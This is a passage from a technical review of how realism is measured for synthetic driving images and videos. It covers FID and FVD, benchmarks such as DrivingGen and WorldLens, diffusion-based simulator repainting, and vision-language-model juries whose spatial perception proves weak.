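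Chen shows that a low FID does not guarantee recognisable images. Starting from random noise, Chen adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings matched those of an ImageNet reference set. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs from outside the reference set. Ordinary generators do not produce such images.

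For the same reason, the score of a whole set may barely change when a few images contain a floating car. In the one-number example, suppose a floating car shifts an image's value by 1, as much as the normal spread, and one image in 100 contains such a car. The mean moves by 0.01, and the FID rises by about 0.0001. A training set of 10,000 images would contain 100 floating cars with no visible effect on the score. Finding them requires a measure that works on single images, such as relative Mahalanobis distance, or a judge who looks at the images.

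Better images can have a worse FID. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally gave better images, according to ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. As steps increased, FID improved against two reference collections of faces but got worse against three varied collections, including COCO. The pattern was the same with KID and with a newer feature network, so replacing Inception-v3 does not solve the problem.

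Lee and Kim traced the COCO result to specific features. Almost a quarter of the distance lay along one direction in the embeddings, which ran from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. The generated images were simpler than the photographs, and this direction accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID with extra steps. By the same logic, comparison with a reference set full of busy traffic would penalize a correct picture of a lone moose on an empty road.

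### Video and text prompts

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the FID formula to short clips. The embeddings come from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions in video, so they include some information about motion. But Lee and Kim report that FVD depends more on how individual frames look than on motion, and that a flickering clip can still score well. FVD also has FID's problem with the reference set, because even a realistic clip of a blizzard is far from clips of sunny traffic.

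CLIP score needs no reference photographs. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) computes it as the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the caption. The score should be low for the generator that ignored the word "blizzard". But it doesn't test realism, because a film poster of a tornado may match the word "tornado" better than a photograph does, just as FrozenDrive's night scenes outscored real ones.

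CLIP is also weak on spatial relations, so a car in the wrong lane may barely lower an image's CLIP score. *Stable-Pose* (2024), a paper on generating people in given poses, warns that FID and CLIP score together don't give a full assessment. It used a separate detector to check the poses, and a developer could check vehicle positions the same way.

### FID values on nuScenes

Driving researchers most often calculate FID on nuScenes. *MagicDrive* (2023), for example, tested its generator on recreating the 150 validation scenes from their annotations. The values below come from *ConsisDrive* (2026), *ReWorld* (2026) and *HelloWorld* (2026).

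| Generator | Date | FID | Listed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveGAN | 2021 | 73.4 | *ReWorld* |
| BEVGen | 2023 | 25.54 | *HelloWorld* |
| MagicDrive, single images | 2023 | 16.20 | *HelloWorld* |
| Vista | 2024 | 6.90 | *HelloWorld*, *ReWorld* |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 2024 | 25.00 | *HelloWorld* |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 2024 | 11.2 | *ConsisDrive* |
| ConsisDrive | February 2026 | 3.88 | *ConsisDrive* |
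| ReWorld | June 2026 | 4.4 | *ReWorld* |
| HelloWorld, short clips | September 2026 | 7.75 | *HelloWorld* |
| HelloWorld, long clips | September 2026 | 17.81 | *HelloWorld* |

The drop in FID from 73.4 to about 4 is too large to be a measurement artifact, and generators did get much better at recreating nuScenes. Small differences in FID are weaker evidence of a difference in quality. The two FID values for DriveDreamer-2 differ by more than a factor of two, and the accompanying FVD values differ by nearly a factor of two, so they probably come from different set-ups. HelloWorld's FID more than doubles when the clips get longer. Some of these systems also generate a single camera view, while others generate several that must match.

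These values are weak evidence about rare scenes because nuScenes contains so few of them. *DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that normal sunny daytime makes up more than 80% of the nuScenes validation data. A generator that lowers its FID from 7 to 4 has come closer to ordinary traffic in Boston and Singapore. Its images of hurricanes could have improved or worsened without changing the score, because the evaluation didn't include any.

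### DrivingGen

Zhou and colleagues built DrivingGen, released in January 2026, partly to correct this bias. Each of its 400 test cases has a front-camera image and a written description of what happens next, and half also have a path for the car to follow. A video model continues the scene for 100 frames.

The 200 cases without a path come from internet videos filmed around the world. About 13% show snow, another 13% show fog, and half take place at night, sunrise or sunset. Some show floods, sandstorms or heavy snowfall at night. The other 200 come from five driving datasets recorded in Europe, China, Japan and the United States.

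DrivingGen measures visual realism with FVD, with a CLIP-based estimate of how good the frames look to people, and with a test for flicker. The flicker test tracks the average brightness of the frames and fails a clip if too much of the variation is concentrated around one frequency. Flicker matters for driving because pulsing LED lamps can cause a similar effect in real camera footage.

To assess the trajectory, a program reconstructs the car's path from the generated video by matching points between frames and estimating depth. If it loses track, it continues the path at constant speed with small random disturbances, so that the worst videos still get a score. The researchers then calculate:

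- **Fréchet Trajectory Distance:** the FID formula applied to embeddings of the paths, which come from a network for predicting traffic.
- **Trajectory quality:** a combined score that falls with jerky acceleration, sharp turns, zigzags and failure to move.
- **Alignment:** the average distance between the reconstructed path and the requested one, and a comparison of the two shapes.

For temporal consistency, DrivingGen compares the embeddings of successive frames, and does the same for each tracked road user. It samples slow videos less often, so that a nearly still video doesn't win automatically. When a road user vanishes, a VLM looks at three frames and decides whether the cause was natural, such as a passing lorry. Another score measures how steady the speed and acceleration are. For speed, it is

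exp(−standard deviation / mean)

A car that averages 10 m/s scores 0.82 if the standard deviation of its speed is 2 m/s and 0.37 if it is 10 m/s.

Zhou and colleagues tested 14 models, all released by 2025. The table shows results for seven of them on the internet videos. The second-to-last column gives the share of videos in which no road user disappeared unnaturally, and the last gives each model's rank across all measures.

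| Model | FVD (lower is better) | Image quality | Trajectory quality | No unnatural disappearance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.1 | 693 | 0.554 | 0.644 | 94% | 1 |
| Gen-3 Alpha Turbo | 801 | 0.546 | 0.654 | 95% | 2 |
| Wan2.2 | 609 | 0.535 | 0.598 | 91% | 4 |
| Vista | 676 | 0.434 | 0.603 | 82% | 6 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 524 | 0.493 | 0.599 | 87% | 8 |
| VaViM | 1,447 | 0.469 | 0.312 | 98% | 9 |
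| CogVideoX | 621 | 0.493 | 0.386 | 77% | 12 |

Reporting only FVD would have hidden some of the models' strengths and weaknesses. Cosmos-Predict2 had the best FVD of the 14 models but ranked eighth. CogVideoX had the third-best FVD, but road users vanished without cause in almost a quarter of its videos. VaViM had the worst FVD but kept road users in view most reliably.

The commercial models Kling and Gen-3 did best overall. When a path was requested, Vista, a model built for driving, followed it most closely, but its images looked worse. Its average error was 19.7 m, against 30.0 m for Kling. Even 19.7 m is several lane widths, though part of that error may come from the program that reconstructs the path, which is less accurate when the video is blurry or its geometry is unstable.

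Wan2.2's FVD also differed greatly between the two halves of the benchmark, at 609 on the internet videos and 194 on the driving datasets. The halves use different reference videos and prompts, so a model's FVD values are not comparable across them, just as FID values are not comparable across datasets.

Zhou and colleagues checked six of the measures against the choices of people who picked the better of two videos. They ranked the models by how often each one won and compared this ranking with the automatic one. They report a close match, though a weaker one for the trajectory measures. This supports using the scores to rank models, but it does not establish that the scores can pick out the faulty video in a batch.

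DrivingGen tests many more conditions than nuScenes, but its results don't establish how well models generate each one. The published rankings average over all weather, and snow makes up only 13% of the 200 cases, or about 26 clips, which is far too few for a separate FVD. Each test also starts from a real frame, so a model only has to continue a flood already shown in that frame, rather than generate one from scratch. The researchers acknowledge that they can evaluate only events that have happened.

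Some of the trajectory scores favour uneventful driving. A car that brakes hard for a deer loses points for comfort and consistency because of its high jerk and unsteady speed, even though it behaved correctly. However, a car that hovers half a metre above the road in every frame could pass all the consistency tests.

### Measures of geometry and physics

Several measures from 2025 and 2026 test the geometry of generated video more directly. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) turns each video into a 3D reconstruction that changes over time, and renders that reconstruction from the original camera positions. If the video shows a consistent world, the new frames match the original ones. PSNR and SSIM can measure this match because each generated frame serves as the reference for its re-rendered version. If shapes shift between frames, the reconstruction fills with stray blobs and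 the match gets worse.

This test needs no real footage, but a companion test compares the reconstruction's depth with the depth of one made from the corresponding real video. Other measures check whether estimated depth changes smoothly from frame to frame and whether neighbouring cameras show matching details where their views overlap.

Of the six models in this part of *WorldLens*, DiST-4D had the lowest FVD (58), followed by OpenDWM (90). But OpenDWM generated more convincing individual vehicles and pedestrians, scoring 36 to DiST-4D's 30, and DriveDreamer-2 had the smallest depth error despite an FVD of 127. A model's FVD therefore did not predict the quality of its objects or geometry very well.

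Ten annotators also rated the videos from 1 to 10, and the averages were only about 2 to 3. MagicDrive had the largest depth error and also received the lowest ratings. The rankings by depth error and by human rating did not match at the top. Annotators rated DiST-4D highest for physical plausibility, at 2.58, and OpenDWM highest for realism, at 2.76. DriveDreamer-2 ranked first in neither category despite its small depth error.

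Liang and colleagues found a strong correlation between realism and 3D consistency, but both were human ratings, so the correlation does not validate the automatic measures. The annotators saw a depth map and 3D boxes beside each video, which may have drawn their attention to geometry.

HelloWorld uses a rule from camera geometry that a point in one camera's image must lie on a particular line, called the epipolar line, in a neighbouring camera's image. A program can measure the point's distance from that line as an error without knowing what the point belongs to. Real video had an average error of 1.73 rather than zero because matching points between images is never perfect. The error was 4.18 for HelloWorld's main model when it started from a real first frame, and 6.55 for Cosmos-Transfer2.5.

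Without the real first frame, HelloWorld's epipolar error rose to 4.89, but its average on VBench, a set of visual quality measures, improved slightly from 0.775 to 0.790. Visual quality scores can therefore improve while geometry gets worse. The epipolar test can also miss errors, such as a hovering car that all cameras show at the same point in space.

Physical plausibility is harder to express as a formula, so researchers have begun to use VLMs to score it. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) used both such a score and measures of visual quality as rewards when training a driving video model. Fifteen experts then compared videos from 60 scenarios and preferred the new model's physics to the strongest rival's by a statistically significant margin. This suggests that the training helped, but it does not show how often the VLM and the experts would agree about a particular video.

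For single pictures, the highest agreement with people is still the 87% achieved by Gu and colleagues' automatic check of left and right. Such checks, like comparing an object's height with its distance below the horizon, use a rule that holds in any weather in place of the missing real photographs. They work as long as the program can find the objects and the horizon.

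## Judging realism with people and with vision-language models

People can judge a picture of a hurricane without a reference set of hurricane photographs, because they know roughly what wind, rain and roads look like. But human ratings, such as those for CoLT-Drive, are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly use VLMs instead. VLMs recognise fog and snow well, but it is less clear that they notice an object of the wrong size or in the wrong place.

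### Three ways to repaint a simulator

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, combined human ratings with a driving test. They used the Udacity simulator, in which a car drives around a closed track at different times of day and in rain, snow or fog. With diffusion models, they repainted the simulator's camera images in 52 conditions, including dust storms, lightning, smoke, deserts and the streets of particular cities. They left out rain and snow because slippery roads can require different steering, and they wanted the correct driving action to stay the same after the edit.

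They compared three strategies:

- Instruction-editing gives a model called InstructPix2Pix the whole image and a command such as "change season to autumn". A high text guidance strength can change the shape of the road, while staying too close to the original image can leave the edit barely visible.
- Inpainting keeps the road pixels exactly as they are and has Stable Diffusion repaint everything else. The simulator supplies a perfect mask of the road.
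- Inpainting with refinement adds noise to the inpainted picture and removes it again, so that the old road and the new surroundings match better. An outline of the original image guides this step, because the road can now change too.

An automatic check then compares the road before and after the edit. A segmentation network marks the road in both images, and the program scores the similarity from 0 to 1 and discards any edit that scores below 0.9. Baresi and colleagues chose this threshold by hand after comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns.

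The check discarded about 48% of the instruction-edited images, 12% of the refined ones and less than 1% of the inpainted ones. The HazardForge and CoLT-Drive papers do not report such rejection rates. However, the check covers only the shape of the road, so it would not reject an image for showing a tree growing out of a roof.

### The two surveys

Baresi and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and among their own contacts, and kept the answers of 35 who passed the control questions. In the first survey, participants saw pairs of images, one original and one edited, and judged whether both showed the same road, paying attention to its shape and the direction of the turn. The researchers chose 108 pairs, half of which the automatic check had accepted. They counted a verdict only if at least two thirds of the participants agreed, as they did for 87 pairs.

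| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the edit | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the edit | 16 | 20 |

The researchers report the three wrong acceptances as 3%, their share of all 87 pairs. A developer would care more about their share of the accepted images, which is 3 out of 51, or 6%. The check also rejected a quarter of the edits that people considered valid. People agreed with each other on 51 of the 54 accepted pairs but only 36 of the 54 rejected ones, so many rejected edits were ambiguous to people as well.

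In the second survey, participants rated single images from 1 (not realistic) to 5 (very realistic). They saw 18 images from each strategy, 18 untouched simulator images and 18 real photographs. All the edited images had already passed the road check. Participants found both kinds of inpainting more realistic than instruction-editing, with a medium effect size, and refinement slightly more realistic than plain inpainting. The paper shows the ratings of simulator images and real photographs only in a chart, and its significance tests compare only the three strategies. The results therefore support a ranking of the strategies, but the paper gives no figure for the difference in realism between the best strategy and real photographs.

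### Driving failures in the repainted simulator

The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, too slow for a running simulation. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained faster networks to imitate them, one for each condition and strategy. These networks took about 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test by less than 2%.

Four lane-keeping systems then drove in nine of the conditions, which the researchers had sorted by how much they differed from the systems' own training images. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were familiar; autumn, desert and winter were in between; and dust storm, forest and night were OOD relative to those images. A failure means the car left its lane or hit something.

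| Strategy | Familiar | In between | OOD | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The simulator's built-in conditions produced only 31 failures. The researchers emphasise this roughly twentyfold difference, but part of it comes from the number of tests, since the repainted conditions were used in 108 runs and the simulator has only a few conditions of its own.

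The strategy that people found least realistic caused more than two thirds of the failures. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the driving systems. But instruction-edited images also differed more from the training images, and they can change the look of the road surface, as a real dust storm would, which matters to a lane-keeping system. The experiment can't separate these causes. The surveys help less than they seem to, because participants rated images from the diffusion models, while the cars drove on images from faster models that imitate them.

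In a smaller trial, the researchers tested InterFuser, a system that uses three cameras and lidar, on city streets in the CARLA simulator. They extended the semantic check to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles in the repainted scenes, but did neither in the original ones. Retraining the lane-keeping systems on a mix of original and repainted images reduced their failures in the simulator's own conditions by 35% on average, so the images were useful for training despite their flaws.

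### Three models as judges

A survey of 35 people can cover a few hundred images. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues at Advai, a London company, replaced the people with a jury of several vision-language models (VLMs). Each VLM accepts or rejects an image, and the program averages their votes.

The researchers took 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes, and used six methods to add fog, rain, snow or night to each. Four were image-editing models from 2025: FLUX.1 Kontext, Qwen Image Edit Plus from Alibaba, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google and GPT-Image-1 from OpenAI. The other two, imgaug and albumentations, are software libraries that apply fixed rules, such as adding noise for rain or darkening the picture for night.

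The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each saw the original and the edited image and voted to accept the edit only if the new condition looked real and the edit preserved the rest of the scene. Ruck and colleagues asked for a yes or no because language models' scores tend to cluster around a few values. Qwen3-VL's average score of 4.99 out of 5 for RealWeather may be an example.

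The table shows the share of votes in favour. The values marked "about" follow from the paper's averages and rejection counts.

| Images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.992 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Qwen | 0.975 | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.958 | 0.948 |
| Gemini | 0.924 | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.958 | 0.902 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.916 | 0.817 | 0.858 | 0.840 | 0.858 |
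| Flux | 0.739 | about 0.66 | 0.925 | 0.176 | 0.626 |
| imgaug | 0.617 | about 0.19 | about 0.08 | 0.158 | 0.263 |
| albumentations | 0.642 | about 0.17 | 0.033 | 0.125 | 0.242 |

The best editor won about 3.6 times as many votes as the better of the two libraries. Flux did well on snow but often made its night scenes almost black.

Qwen's snow images beat real snow photographs by only one vote out of 120. The judges also had a different task for the real photographs. They saw one image at a time and judged only whether the condition looked real, so a real photograph could not fail for altered content. On the other hand, real rain is sometimes light, and an editor that always adds a downpour can make the judges' decision easier. Ruck and colleagues raise this possibility and prefer to treat the votes as a ranking of methods rather than an absolute measure of quality.

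### How far the judges agreed

Agreement between two judges can be misleading, because two models that accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *p* is the share of images on which the two judges agree, and *e* is the share expected if each judge voted randomly at its own acceptance rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

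Claude accepted 75.9% of the edited images and GPT-4o accepted 72.2%, so they would agree by chance on about 61% of the images (0.759 × 0.722 + 0.241 × 0.278). They agreed on about 88%, based on their kappa of 0.69. Gemini accepted only 43.8%. Its kappa was 0.45 with GPT-4o and 0.37 with Claude, and a kappa of 0.37 here corresponds to agreement on about 66% of the images.

Kappa was even lower for real photographs, at 0.13 to 0.33, largely because of how it is calculated. When two judges each accept more than 90% of the images, chance agreement is close to 90%, so a few split votes are enough to lower kappa. By the same calculation, Claude and GPT-4o agreed on about 91% of the real photographs. Ruck and colleagues instead suggest that the judges apply different thresholds even to genuine images.

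The gap between Gemini and the other two affects the headline scores a good deal:

| Method | Gemini alone | Claude and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.850 | 0.997 |
| Gemini | 0.744 | 0.981 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.625 | 0.975 |
| Flux | 0.381 | 0.748 |
| imgaug | 0.013 | 0.389 |
| albumentations | 0.013 | 0.356 |

Claude and GPT-4o accepted nearly everything from the top three editors, so most of the difference among those editors comes from Gemini's votes. Gemini also accepted 99.4% of the real photographs, more than Claude or GPT-4o. It was therefore much better than the other two at telling edited images from real ones. It may have detected actual flaws, or it may have applied a stricter standard because the prompt identified the image as edited.

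The researchers found no sign that judges favour images from their own company, and suggest that Gemini may even be harder on its own. As evidence, they compare Gemini's votes on Gemini images with the jury's average. But Gemini scored every method below the jury's average. Its scores were lower than the other two judges' by 0.24 for Gemini images, 0.15 for Qwen's and 0.35 for GPT-Image-1's, which suggests that it neither favours Gemini images nor scores them unusually harshly.

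### Why the jury rejected good editors

Ruck and colleagues had three language models read the explanation for each rejection and decide whether it cited an unrealistic look, altered content or both. Over all methods, 80% of the classifications named only an unrealistic look. The best editors failed differently:

| Method | Votes against | Altered content only | Unrealistic look only |
|---|---|---|---|
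| GPT-Image-1 | 68 | 74.0% | 17.6% |
| Qwen | 25 | 66.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini | 47 | 36.2% | 58.2% |
| Flux | 179 | 1.3% | 77.7% |
| imgaug | 353 | 0.0% | 97.5% |

In one foggy image from Qwen, the fog was convincing and became denser with distance, but a black car and a white van in the middle of the road had disappeared. Someone who saw only the edited image could have rated it highly for realism. For a developer who reuses the original labels, this image is worse than an ugly one, because the labels mark two vehicles that are no longer there.

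The percentages describe rejected images only. GPT-Image-1's 74% corresponds to about 50 of its 480 votes, or one in ten, and Qwen's 66.7% to about 17, or one in thirty. The classification also depends on the quality of each judge's explanation. The three language models agreed less often about altered content than about an unrealistic look, partly because the phrase "details are lost" can describe either a mistake or ordinary fog.

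### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ruck and colleagues also used a measure that, unlike FID, gives every image its own score. They passed real photographs of each condition through CLIP and calculated the mean *m* and covariance matrix *C* of the embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image with embedding *x* is

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*)]

If the embedding were a single number, this would be the distance from the mean divided by the spread. An image 6 units from the mean would be unusual if real photographs typically vary by 1 unit, but not if they vary by 6.

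The plain distance has a drawback. An edited photograph may show an unusual street, which makes it distant from real night photographs even if the night itself is perfect. The relative version therefore subtracts the distance to a background set, which contains the real photographs of all four conditions:

relative distance = *d*(to real night photographs) − *d*(to all real photographs of bad conditions)

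In an invented example, an embedding has two numbers, one for darkness and one for street type. Real night photographs have a mean darkness of 8 and a spread of 1, while the background set has a mean of 2 and a spread of 4. The edited street lies 3 spreads from the mean of both sets.

- For a perfect night with a darkness of 8, the distance to night is √(0² + 3²) = 3, and the distance to the background is √(1.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.4. The relative distance is about −0.4.
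- For an edit that left the street in daylight, with a darkness of 0, the two distances are √(8² + 3²) ≈ 8.5 and √(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.0. The relative distance is 5.5.

The plain distance gives the perfect night a poor score of 3 because of the street. The subtraction removes nearly all of that.

Averaged over the four conditions, the measure agreed with the jury that the editing models beat the libraries. GPT-Image-1 came closest to real photographs at 46.5, followed by Qwen at 53.7, Gemini at 57.8, Flux at 99.9 and imgaug at 201.5. But it disagreed strongly with the jury about night:

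| Night images | Relative distance | Jury acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 130.3 | 0.840 |
| Gemini | 135.0 | 0.958 |
| Qwen | 185.0 | 0.958 |
| Flux | 219.8 | 0.176 |

Every editor's night images were at least 65 times as far from the reference set as real ones, although the jury accepted nearly all of the night images from Gemini and Qwen. Qwen's snow images had a distance of only 6.3.

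Ruck and colleagues looked at the images on which the two methods disagreed most. The jury had unanimously rejected some nearly black images from Flux (distances of 92 to 142) and unanimously accepted images from Gemini and Qwen with visible streets and plausible lamps (distances of 337 to 406). The researchers conclude that overall colour and brightness dominate the embeddings, so a nearly black image resembles a night photograph, and the measure doesn't capture whether the headlights and street lamps are in sensible places.

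That explanation is convincing for the black pictures, but it doesn't prove that the accepted night images are realistic, because the researchers inspected them without independent raters. As the paper's appendix also mentions, night edits could contain real errors of light and colour that the judges overlooked. The distances may also be unreliable because each condition's covariance matrix comes from roughly 800 photographs, while a CLIP embedding has 768 numbers. That is barely enough data to determine how much the embeddings vary in some directions.

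Like FID, the measure needs hundreds of real photographs of the condition. The jury doesn't, so it could in principle judge images of rarer conditions, such as hurricanes. Ruck and colleagues tested the jury only on fog, rain, snow and night, in one dataset, with editing models from 2025, and did not compare its votes with human ratings. They cite correlations of 0.72 to 0.94 between model scores and human ratings in general image editing, but warn against assuming that these carry over to weather in driving scenes.

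### What VLMs miss in ordinary road scenes

Ruck and colleagues' jury had little need to check for spatial errors, because the original photographs supplied the geometry. Fog is the exception, since its density has to increase with distance. Neither imgaug nor albumentations uses distances, so neither can get this right. One judge rejected a foggy image from albumentations on the grounds that the foreground had faded about as much as the distant buildings. But Gemini accepted only about two images from each library across all conditions, so nearly all the votes for their fog must have come from Claude and GPT-4o. Those two cast at least 72 of their 80 votes in favour of imgaug's fog and at least 75 of 80 for albumentations'. They either failed to detect the error or gave it little weight.

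Tests on real road scenes also give reasons to doubt VLM judges. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built DriveBench from 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions, and tested VLMs with clean images, corrupted images and no image. According to the summary in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), VLMs often give plausible answers that don't depend on what the image shows. In one set of questions about the car's behaviour, "going straight" is the right answer about 79% of the time, so a model can score well without using the image. A VLM judge could similarly give a sensible reason for accepting a picture while barely using the picture itself.

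*DriveSpatial* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tests spatial understanding more directly, with 15,670 questions about scenes from five driving datasets. Many of the questions require combining views from several cameras or moments. People scored 83.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 55.0 and GPT-4o 51.4. The open model Qwen3-VL 8B scored 42.2 on the full set, and 24.2 when it received the questions without any images. The researchers subtract the average error on numerical questions, so the scores are not quite percentages.

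The models did better on some types of question than on others. GPT-5 answered 80.4% of the questions about relative direction correctly, compared with 96.7% for people. On questions that required viewing the scene from another road user's position, it scored 44.9%, compared with 84.7% for people. People were not much better than GPT-5 on questions about hidden objects, scoring 62.6% to its 51.7%.

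GPT-5 scored 52.9 in rain and 53.5 at night, close to its overall score, although Vo and colleagues write that VLMs become much worse in bad weather. GPT-5 is weak in every condition, which is the larger problem. Prompting three open models to reason step by step made them slightly worse, while adding a top-down map of the scene raised their scores by 4.6 to 8.7 points. A judge might therefore do better if a separate program first measured the objects' positions.

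### Newer models and easy questions

GPT-5 and GPT-4o are old models by late 2026. A more recent paper, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy but that earlier models had sometimes got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers. The most common error, at 31%, was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and another 23% were miscounts of objects. Partly hidden objects were involved in 16% of the cases in which a model failed a question. However, only about 9% of the answers from all 18 models were wrong, so perception errors made up about 7% of all answers. A language model classified the causes of the errors, but a second one attributed nearly the same share to perception.

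Reliability matters more to a developer who has to check 10,000 images, so Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answered every question in a group of four similar ones correctly all four times it was asked. GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading model, did so for 90% of the groups of visual questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 for 62%. More time to reason improved the models' perception only a little. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score by 42 points in mathematics and by 3 in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests VLMs on 2,876 perception questions designed to be easy for people, also reports consistent weaknesses.

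In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered the familiar version of a question and overlooked a changed detail. The same error would be serious in a model that judges rare scenes, because it has to detect details such as a deer's hooves ending just above the asphalt instead of touching it.

All four benchmarks test the ability to judge realism only indirectly. Their questions are about specific features of a scene, and the scenes in the driving tests are geometrically correct because they come from real cameras. A judge has to find errors that nobody has pointed out. A VLM could notice a floating lorry even if it can't work out which camera faces left, and it could answer every question about a lorry's position correctly without mentioning that the lorry has no shadow.

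### Direct tests on impossible scenes

Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, tested directly whether models and people can detect spatial errors. They used three views of the same computer-rendered room. In the second view, they replaced one object, such as a chair, with the same object as it appears in the third view, so that its orientation doesn't fit the camera's position. They then gave models and people the first view, with a letter on each object, and the altered second view, and asked them to name the object that didn't fit.

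| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% |
| Guessing | 7.9% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were two of the three judges in Ruck and colleagues' jury. Even these low scores overstate how well the models detect errors. When the researchers left the second view unaltered, GPT-5 still picked the supposedly wrong object 13.7% of the time and Qwen3-VL 22.0%, probably because the models tend to choose the same kinds of object as the selection procedure. Only the difference between the scores with and without the alteration, about 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and 6 for Qwen3-VL, reflects the error itself.

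Visibly tilted or unsupported objects were only slightly easier to spot than subtler ones. GPT-5 found 35.3% of these and 30.4% of the subtler ones, while people found 86.3% and 80.1%. More reasoning effort didn't improve GPT-5's detection.

The test differs from judging a road picture because it used indoor scenes and required comparing two views. The researchers scaled each pasted object to the size of the original, so the results don't cover objects of the wrong size, such as HazardForge's possible 3 m fox. Khangaonkar and colleagues also tested no models from the generation that did so well in *Humanity's First Exam*. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists further failures to spot anomalies in pictures, but the studies it cites on that task date from 2023.

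For video, *TRAVL* (2025) introduced ImplausiBench, a test that pairs 150 real videos with generated versions that contain a clear physical violation. A model must answer correctly for both, because otherwise one that rejected every video would appear to catch every error. *TRAVL* also found that the answer options in an earlier test gave models a hint even without the video.

VLMs may do better when they answer a specific question about a single picture. Wang, Hu and colleagues used one to check generated images, and its balanced accuracy was 73% even on relative size and occlusion, where it was less reliable than on other skills.

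### More judges, same blind spots

Adding judges helps only under some conditions. Suppose that each of three judges independently notices a misplaced object with probability *q*. The probability that at least two notice it is

3*q*² − 2*q*³

With *q* = 0.3, a majority of the three judges rejects a flawed image about 22% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. If one objection is enough to reject the image, the probability rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but more good images are lost. If each judge accepts 95% of good images, all three accept only about 86%. That loss is often tolerable because a developer can generate more images.

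Ruck and colleagues averaged the votes, which works for ranking methods but can hide a problem that only one judge detected. For example, an image that only Gemini rejected still scores 0.67. The three judges unanimously accepted only about 40% of the edited images, although the average acceptance rate was 64%.

A veto would catch fewer errors than calculated because real judges are not independent. Khangaonkar and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same pairs of images, and a weighted vote of all their models reached 35.0%, barely more than GPT-5 alone. For catching floating or wrongly sized objects, a developer would gain more from adding a person or a program that compares each object's height with its distance below the horizon than from adding a fourth VLM.

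## What unrealistic images do to training and testing

How carefully a developer should check for floating or oversized objects depends on whether the images are for training or testing. In training, a model learns from thousands of images, and a faulty one can still be useful if its label is right and the fault is irrelevant to the model's task. In testing, the system's response to each image is compared with an expected answer, so a fault can make the system fail in a situation it would handle on a real road, or pass in one it wouldn't.

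The pedestrian in the earlier example stands 20 m away but appears 180 pixels tall, twice the correct height. A detector that only draws boxes around people can learn from this image with little harm, but one that also estimates distance may learn the wrong relation between height and distance. In a test, a car that relied on apparent height would brake as if the person were only 10 m away, so the result would be poor evidence of how it responds to a real person at 20 m.

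### Early gains from flawed weather images

Training on WEDGE made detectors better at finding trucks in real images of bad weather but worse at finding people and buses. *Time To Shine* reported more consistent gains, though only for cars. The team had ChatGPT write descriptions of traffic in fog, rain and snow, generated 18,000 images with the 2023 versions of Midjourney, and labelled the cars in 1,538 images selected for quality. They then fine-tuned four detectors on sets of 1,024 images, which were either all clear-weather photographs or an equal mix of clear-weather photographs and synthetic images of one condition.

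On real photographs, the mix raised Faster R-CNN's AP for cars from 49.2 to 53.2 in fog and from 53.7 to 56.1 in snow. It made almost no difference in rain (43.0 and 43.4). All four detectors improved in fog, by 1.1 to 4.0 points. However, applying a simple fog filter to clear photographs produced about half of Faster R-CNN's gain, and two of the four detectors had scored higher in fog before any fine-tuning. The researchers consider the last comparison unfair because the detectors' original training set was far larger than theirs, but it still matters to a developer who already has such a detector.

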